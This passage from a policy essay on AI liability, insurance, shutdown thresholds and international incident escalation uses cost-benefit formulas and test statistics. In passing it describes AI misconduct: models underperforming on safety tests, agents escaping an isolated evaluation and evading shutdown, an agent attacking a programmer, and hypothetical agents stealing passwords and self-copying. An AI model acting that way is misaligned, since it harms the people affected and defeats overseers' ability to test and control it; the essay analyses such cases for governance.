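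Compulsory insurance may be the most useful part of Weil's plan. By February 2026, the required cover rose with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). An insurer has to judge the risk before it sells a policy, so a developer that couldn't get cover would have to change its model or keep it off the market. Measuring capabilities would still be a problem, but the job would fall to the insurer, which loses money if it gets the answer wrong.

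*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would also make developers strictly liable, but only up to a fixed limit, as US law does for nuclear plants. Weil objects that a limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring catastrophes. The paper replies that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. This is true of harm that would bankrupt the developer, but a low limit would weaken deterrence for large accidents that the developer could afford to pay for.

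Weil's punitive damages add little for reversible failures, fast or slow, because a solvent developer could pay ordinary damages in full. They could still help with the drug-dose model if its early errors were signs of a wider fault. They are mainly meant to deter fast, irreversible failures, but near misses of that kind may be too rare for the punitive damages to account for the expected harm.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

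In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable once its models had killed at least 100 people, substantially injured at least 500 or done more than $1 billion of property damage. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also trigger liability, with no minimum loss. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

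The bill adds up deaths, injuries and damage from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so it would cover harm spread over many small incidents, which the single-incident rule in SB 53 excludes. But the drug-dose model causes 24 deaths a year, so it would never reach 100 deaths in that period. The families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. The billing model might also fall outside the bill, because an overcharge isn't clearly damage to property.

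The bill suits fast, reversible failures best. If a frontier model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, the disruption of hospitals and airlines would probably be enough to meet the damage threshold, and a large developer could afford to pay several billion dollars. Victims need such a remedy because, according to the Society of Actuaries, insurance was likely to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the estimated CrowdStrike losses.

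The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of one derived from it, within five years of release. This could make developers more careful before release, the only time when care can make a difference. However, copies will still exist after five years, and the developer wouldn't be liable under this clause for an attack in the sixth year.

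The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. It also describes the possible harm as more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If so, most developers couldn't absorb it either, and the bill doesn't require them to carry insurance or set money aside. If a disaster killed a million people, the developer with $500 billion would owe $13.7 trillion and could pay less than 4 per cent of it.

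## Choosing the level and combining triggers

No developer could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, so a government would still want the power to stop a model beforehand. The legislature then has to decide how large and how likely the harm must be before the government can use that power.

### When an order is worth its cost

Officials who stop a model accept a fairly certain cost to avoid a harm that might never happen. If C is the cost of the order, H is the harm it would avert and p is the probability of that harm without the order, the order is worth issuing when

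p × H > C

The two sides are equal at the critical probability:

p* = C ÷ H

If a hypothetical model earns $20 million a day, shutting it down for 14 days would lose $280 million in sales. If the shutdown would prevent $1 billion of harm, officials should act once they put the chance of that harm above 28 per cent. If it would prevent $10 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 2.8 per cent.

H includes only the harm that the order would prevent. If attackers could switch to another model and do half the damage anyway, H falls to $500 million and the critical probability doubles to 56 per cent. A halt that delays the harm by two weeks prevents almost none of it, unless the developer uses the time to fix the fault.

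Doctors reason the same way. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

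The formula gives an awkward result for a large AI company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to 30 September, or about $185 million a day. Halting everything Anthropic sells for 14 days would therefore lose it about $2.6 billion. Dividing this by the $1 billion in Anthropic's draft bill gives a critical probability of 260 per cent. If lost revenue is the right measure of cost, even a $1 billion loss that was sure to happen wouldn't justify the halt.

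This shows that one harm threshold can't suit every order, because $1 billion is too low for halting a whole company of this size and too high for halting a model that few people use. The critical probability can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so a 14-day halt then would have cost it about $213 million, and the critical probability would have been 21 per cent. If officials counted cost this way, halting a company would become harder to justify as its revenue grew, especially for the fastest-growing companies.

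It doesn't show that $1 billion is the wrong threshold for Anthropic's draft. The figure is a minimum, and a model that meets it could cause far greater losses. For the disaster with a million deaths, where the loss is $13.7 trillion, the critical probability for the same halt is only about 1 in 5,300. An order would also normally cover one model, not a company's whole business.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a halt would cost society. Many customers would buy from a rival or wait two weeks, so much of the $2.6 billion would go to rivals or arrive later. But a hospital that couldn't switch might lose far more than it pays for the model. The cost to society could be well above or below the revenue, and nobody seems to have estimated it.

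For the largest harms, the formula is hard to use because no test can distinguish a 1-in-5,000 chance of a pandemic from a 1-in-50,000 chance. The decision would rest mostly on guesswork, which is another reason to make developers show that their safeguards work.

### What a failed test is worth

Officials often have to estimate p from a test result. Suppose 1 new model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Among 2,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 safe models. So only 18 of the 117 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, are dangerous.

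If every model earns $20 million a day and each dangerous one would do $1 billion of harm, a 14-day shutdown averts more harm than it costs only when more than 28 per cent of the models are dangerous. If 15 per cent are dangerous, shutting down all 117 models would cost about $33 billion and avert $18 billion of harm.

If a second test, at $5 million per model, is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and 5 of the 99 safe ones. Officials then shut down 21 models, about three-quarters of them dangerous. The tests and shutdowns cost about $6.5 billion and avert about $16 billion in harm. However, the second test wrongly clears about two dangerous models, in addition to the two that the first test missed.

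Medicine has a version of this too. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds. Below the test threshold, a doctor does nothing. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor treats without more tests, and in between, the doctor investigates. For the invented model, the average gain from each choice, in millions of dollars, is:

- Do nothing: 0.
- Shut down at once: 1,000p − 280.
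- Run the second test, then shut down only if it flags the model: 0.9 × 720p − 0.05 × 280 × (1 − p) − 5, which comes to 662p − 19.

The second test is the best choice when p is between about 3 and 77 per cent. A flagged model's p is 15 per cent, well inside that range.

Officials should therefore usually use a less disruptive response before a more disruptive one, with two exceptions. If a model can recognise both tests and underperform on both, the tests' errors are related and the second test adds little. If the harm is fast, it may happen before the testers finish. For an unreleased model, officials can deal with the delay by holding the release until the second result arrives, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that hospitals already use.

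### Gaming and sudden jumps

When a threshold is published, companies know exactly how far they can go. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error which strategies made money under a safety rule. Their seven options ranged from doing much more than the rule required to openly breaking it.

| Rule in the simulation | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (the model's own scale) |
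|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise, with the limit and audit rate adjusted after harm or crowding | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise, with unpredictable audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Adjusting the limit barely reduced the crowding near it. The design in the last row worked better with the same expected number of audits, mostly because of the check on actual harm. Removing that check raised harm back to 0.197, while removing the unpredictable element raised it only to 0.179.

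The firms are synthetic, and He doesn't claim that real ones behave like this. Still, the vague rule did about as well on harm as the best precise one, which is awkward for supporters of precise thresholds. But a vague power to shut down models would bring back Anthropic's fear that the government could act capriciously. A precise threshold with some random inspections of developers just below it seems a better compromise.

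Companies have the most reason to crowd just below a threshold when their duties jump at one number. SB 53's framework duty begins above $500 million of annual revenue. If complying cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, the sale that took a developer past $500 million would also cost it $10 million a year. The developer might delay that sale or book it through another company, even though the sale would not make its models more dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp lines.

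Graded duties reduce the incentive to stop just short of a threshold. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the idea from bank capital rules and applies it to models that companies use internally. A model's score is its effective training compute multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for how independently it acts and another for how many systems and users it can reach. A model with factors of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 20 times as high as one with the same compute and factors of 0.2 and 0.1. As the score rises, the developer has to do more testing, isolate the model more strictly and pay for more independent audits.

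One drawback of multiplying the factors is that a very capable model in a sealed environment scores almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach factor for the most capable models. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, since it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had meant to be isolated.

Developers could also skew the factors in their own favour. Banks have done this with their internal risk models, so international rules now require a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables for the AI factors, outside audits, and publishing both the company's score and the standard one. He accepts that critics could call the measures estimates based on other estimates, and say they might give false assurance. That criticism seems fair for now, because nobody has tried the scores on a real company.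 Even if a regulator used a simpler measure, small steps would still be better than one large one.

### Revising the level and lifting the order

A threshold can go out of date even if nobody games it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called for research on how to update compute thresholds and combine them with capability tests or the number of users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) used training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

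Mehta would review his reporting rules at least once a year, with a faster process for new kinds of risk, and make the whole system expire unless the legislature renewed it. He would also relax the duties when progress slows, partly because rules that visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. But progress may look slow only because companies aren't releasing their best models. His index covers internal models, which helps only if companies report them honestly.

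The threshold for lifting a restriction needs to be lower than the threshold for imposing it. Suppose officials restrict a model when it breaks into a test network in more than 20 per cent of 500 attempts, and lift the restriction when the rate falls below 20 per cent. Chance alone can move the result by three or four percentage points, so a model whose true rate is 20 per cent could change status with every test. Lifting the restriction only after two results below 10 per cent would prevent this. It would also give the developer a clear target, which it could most reliably meet by fixing the fault.

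### Thresholds that depend on words

Many recent proposals set no numerical threshold. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks with their own thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds these thresholds largely qualitative. "Meaningful uplift" for biological weapons, for example, identifies the right concern, but two regulators could apply it differently to the same model.

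A threshold's wording can matter as much as a number would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Meta puts a model at its critical level if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce the risk. But once two developers have models that can do the same dangerous thing, arguably neither uniquely enables it, so the threshold could become harder to meet as the danger spreads.

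The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these promises as "if-then commitments", in which reaching a capability level triggers a stated response. Nvidia's version has five risk scores. Engineers document the results for the lowest scores, a business unit leader must approve a model that scores four, and an independent committee must approve one that scores five. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead sorts risks by urgency and possible consequences, and prioritizes a rapid response when an incident is urgent but fairly local. It deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, so a government could use it to decide where to assign staff, but a court couldn't use it to decide whether an order was lawful.

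### When an incident should go international

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to turn such words into a procedure. It sets out eight criteria, narrowed from 27 possible considerations, for deciding when one country should involve others. An assessor works through the criteria in order, then escalates the incident and mobilises other countries, sends them an alert, or discards the incident.

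| Criterion | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | If so, escalate |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5. Is any one kind of harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Does its spread across borders need an international response? | Escalate or alert, depending on the spread |
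| 7. Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

The three immediate triggers need no confirmed harm. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed that the copies are contained. The third is a developer's lack of a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. These cases leave little time to act, and the developer who sees the danger usually can't see the harm that follows. The World Health Organization has a similar list. Countries must report any case of smallpox, for example, without first judging how serious it is.

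For the fourth criterion, incidents are grouped if they share a cause and happen within a set window, which is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or affected groups, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. This would cover the many small harms that SB 53's single-incident rule leaves out.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and then changed some of the facts:

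| Incident | Result | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | – |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | – |
| The agent platform Moltbook left a database exposed | Alert | Thieves use its access tokens to move money: escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | – |
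| An agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Many such attacks: assess them together, and probably escalate |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unknown | Discard | Confirmed AI help in making ricin: escalate at once |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | – |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert police to violent chats before a school shooting | Discard | The chatbot encouraged the attacker: full assessment |
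| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | – |
| A linked network planted false articles for AI models to train on | Escalate | – |

The criteria worked best for separate, serious events in which AI played a clear role. They worked badly for psychological harm because the severity scale describes mostly physical and financial damage. The Grok images and the chatbot cases were severe by any ordinary standard, yet neither clearly reached level 4, and the scale did not account for child victims. Both incidents escalated because the harm crossed borders, so the same harm within one country might not have been escalated.

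Lasting harms would meet the spread criterion so often that officials would soon ignore it. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania, which would meet the criterion every week for as long as people used the product. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and escalating when the rate rises well above it, as financial regulators do with fraud. Without an agreed rate, each developer in effect chooses its own.

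The time windows can also split up a real pattern. The incidents in the Russian campaign made sense only together, but if one incident in such a series comes after the window has closed, the count starts again. No developer's systems showed the whole campaign; intelligence agencies and journalists found it.

Some of the discards in Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* are hard to reconcile with the written criteria. The second criterion excludes no field of use, but the military case was discarded under a military exclusion, although it would have been the most severe of the ten. The first criterion says to keep an incident while AI's role is unclear, but the ricin plot was discarded immediately. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how three incidents escalated. For the Grok images, one passage attributes the escalation to the severity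 test and another to the spread across borders. If Gomez and Machado can't apply their own criteria consistently without time pressure, officials in an emergency will probably do worse. They recommend rehearsing with real cases to find such problems, and their own tests support this.

The Hugging Face attack, three months after the paper, would probably have triggered at least an alert as a near miss. It is harder to say whether the attack met an immediate trigger. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew where they were, but it didn't know for more than a week, and it could hardly have had a confirmed ability to stop them during that time.

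Escalation in this framework means calling other governments, not shutting anything down. A false alarm takes up a few days of some officials' time, so escalation can rest on much weaker evidence than a shutdown would need. A legislature that copied the immediate triggers into a shutdown law would have to reconsider whether each trigger justified one.

### Ways of combining triggers

A law with several triggers has to specify whether any one of them is enough. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, any one of four events is enough, while Anthropic's draft requires several conditions at once, including an imminent risk and the lack of any alternative.

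Requiring both triggers to fire, rather than either one, stops fewer safe models but misses more dangerous ones. This example uses two triggers with the same error rates as the tests above and again assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If either trigger is enough, officials stop nearly all of the 20 dangerous models among the 2,000, but also 193 safe ones. If both must fire, they stop 16 dangerous models and 5 safe ones.

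A ladder responds more strongly to each successive warning, moving from a report to an inspection, a restriction and finally a shutdown, which avoids a single yes-or-no decision. A hypothetical incident shows how the rules compare. The model again earns $20 million a day, and any order takes effect immediately and lasts 14 days.

- Day 1. An outside test finds that the model can break into company networks, which meets the capability trigger.
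- Day 12. Agents running on the model log in to a shipping firm's systems without permission and copy its passwords, which meets the behaviour trigger.
- Day 20. The agents use the passwords to disrupt several ports. Losses reach $25 million and double every two days.
- Day 24. Losses reach $100 million, which meets the damage trigger.

| Rule | Response | Losses by then | Sales forgone | If the test on day 1 had missed the ability |
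|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger | Shutdown on day 1 | None | $280 million | Shutdown on day 12 |
| Any two triggers | Shutdown on day 12 | None | $280 million | Shutdown on day 24 |
| All three triggers | Shutdown on day 24 | $100 million | $280 million | No shutdown |
| Ladder | Report and inspection from day 1; on day 12, a block on logging in to outside systems | None | $28 million | Block on day 12 |

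Requiring all three triggers is the worst rule here. It lets the damage happen, and a single missed test would prevent officials from acting at all. Acting on any one trigger prevents the losses, but officials would shut down a model with only a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they did this with every flagged model, they would stop five or six safe ones for each dangerous one.

The ladder does best because blocking outside logins costs only a tenth of the model's sales and stops this particular attack. But if the agents had copied themselves to rented servers by day 12, the block wouldn't stop them, and officials would have to shut down whatever they could find. A ladder therefore needs a rule for skipping steps. The theft of weights or a confirmed loss of control could trigger the strongest response immediately. Mehta would similarly let a single dangerous test result tighten controls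 at once, while slower measures set the ordinary duties.

This ladder was also slower than necessary. If blocking outside logins would avert $1 billion of harm at a cost of $28 million, its critical probability is 2.8 per cent, and the test on day 1 had already put the chance of danger at 15 per cent. Officials could have blocked the logins that day and left the shutdown for later. It makes more sense to base the evidence required for each step on that step's cost than to require one more warning every time.

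Officials can also stay on the lower steps too long, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, so each step needs a deadline for moving up or closing the case. The lower steps need their own legal authority too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce might have no power to block the logins on day 12, because password theft at one shipping firm might not count as a catastrophic risk.
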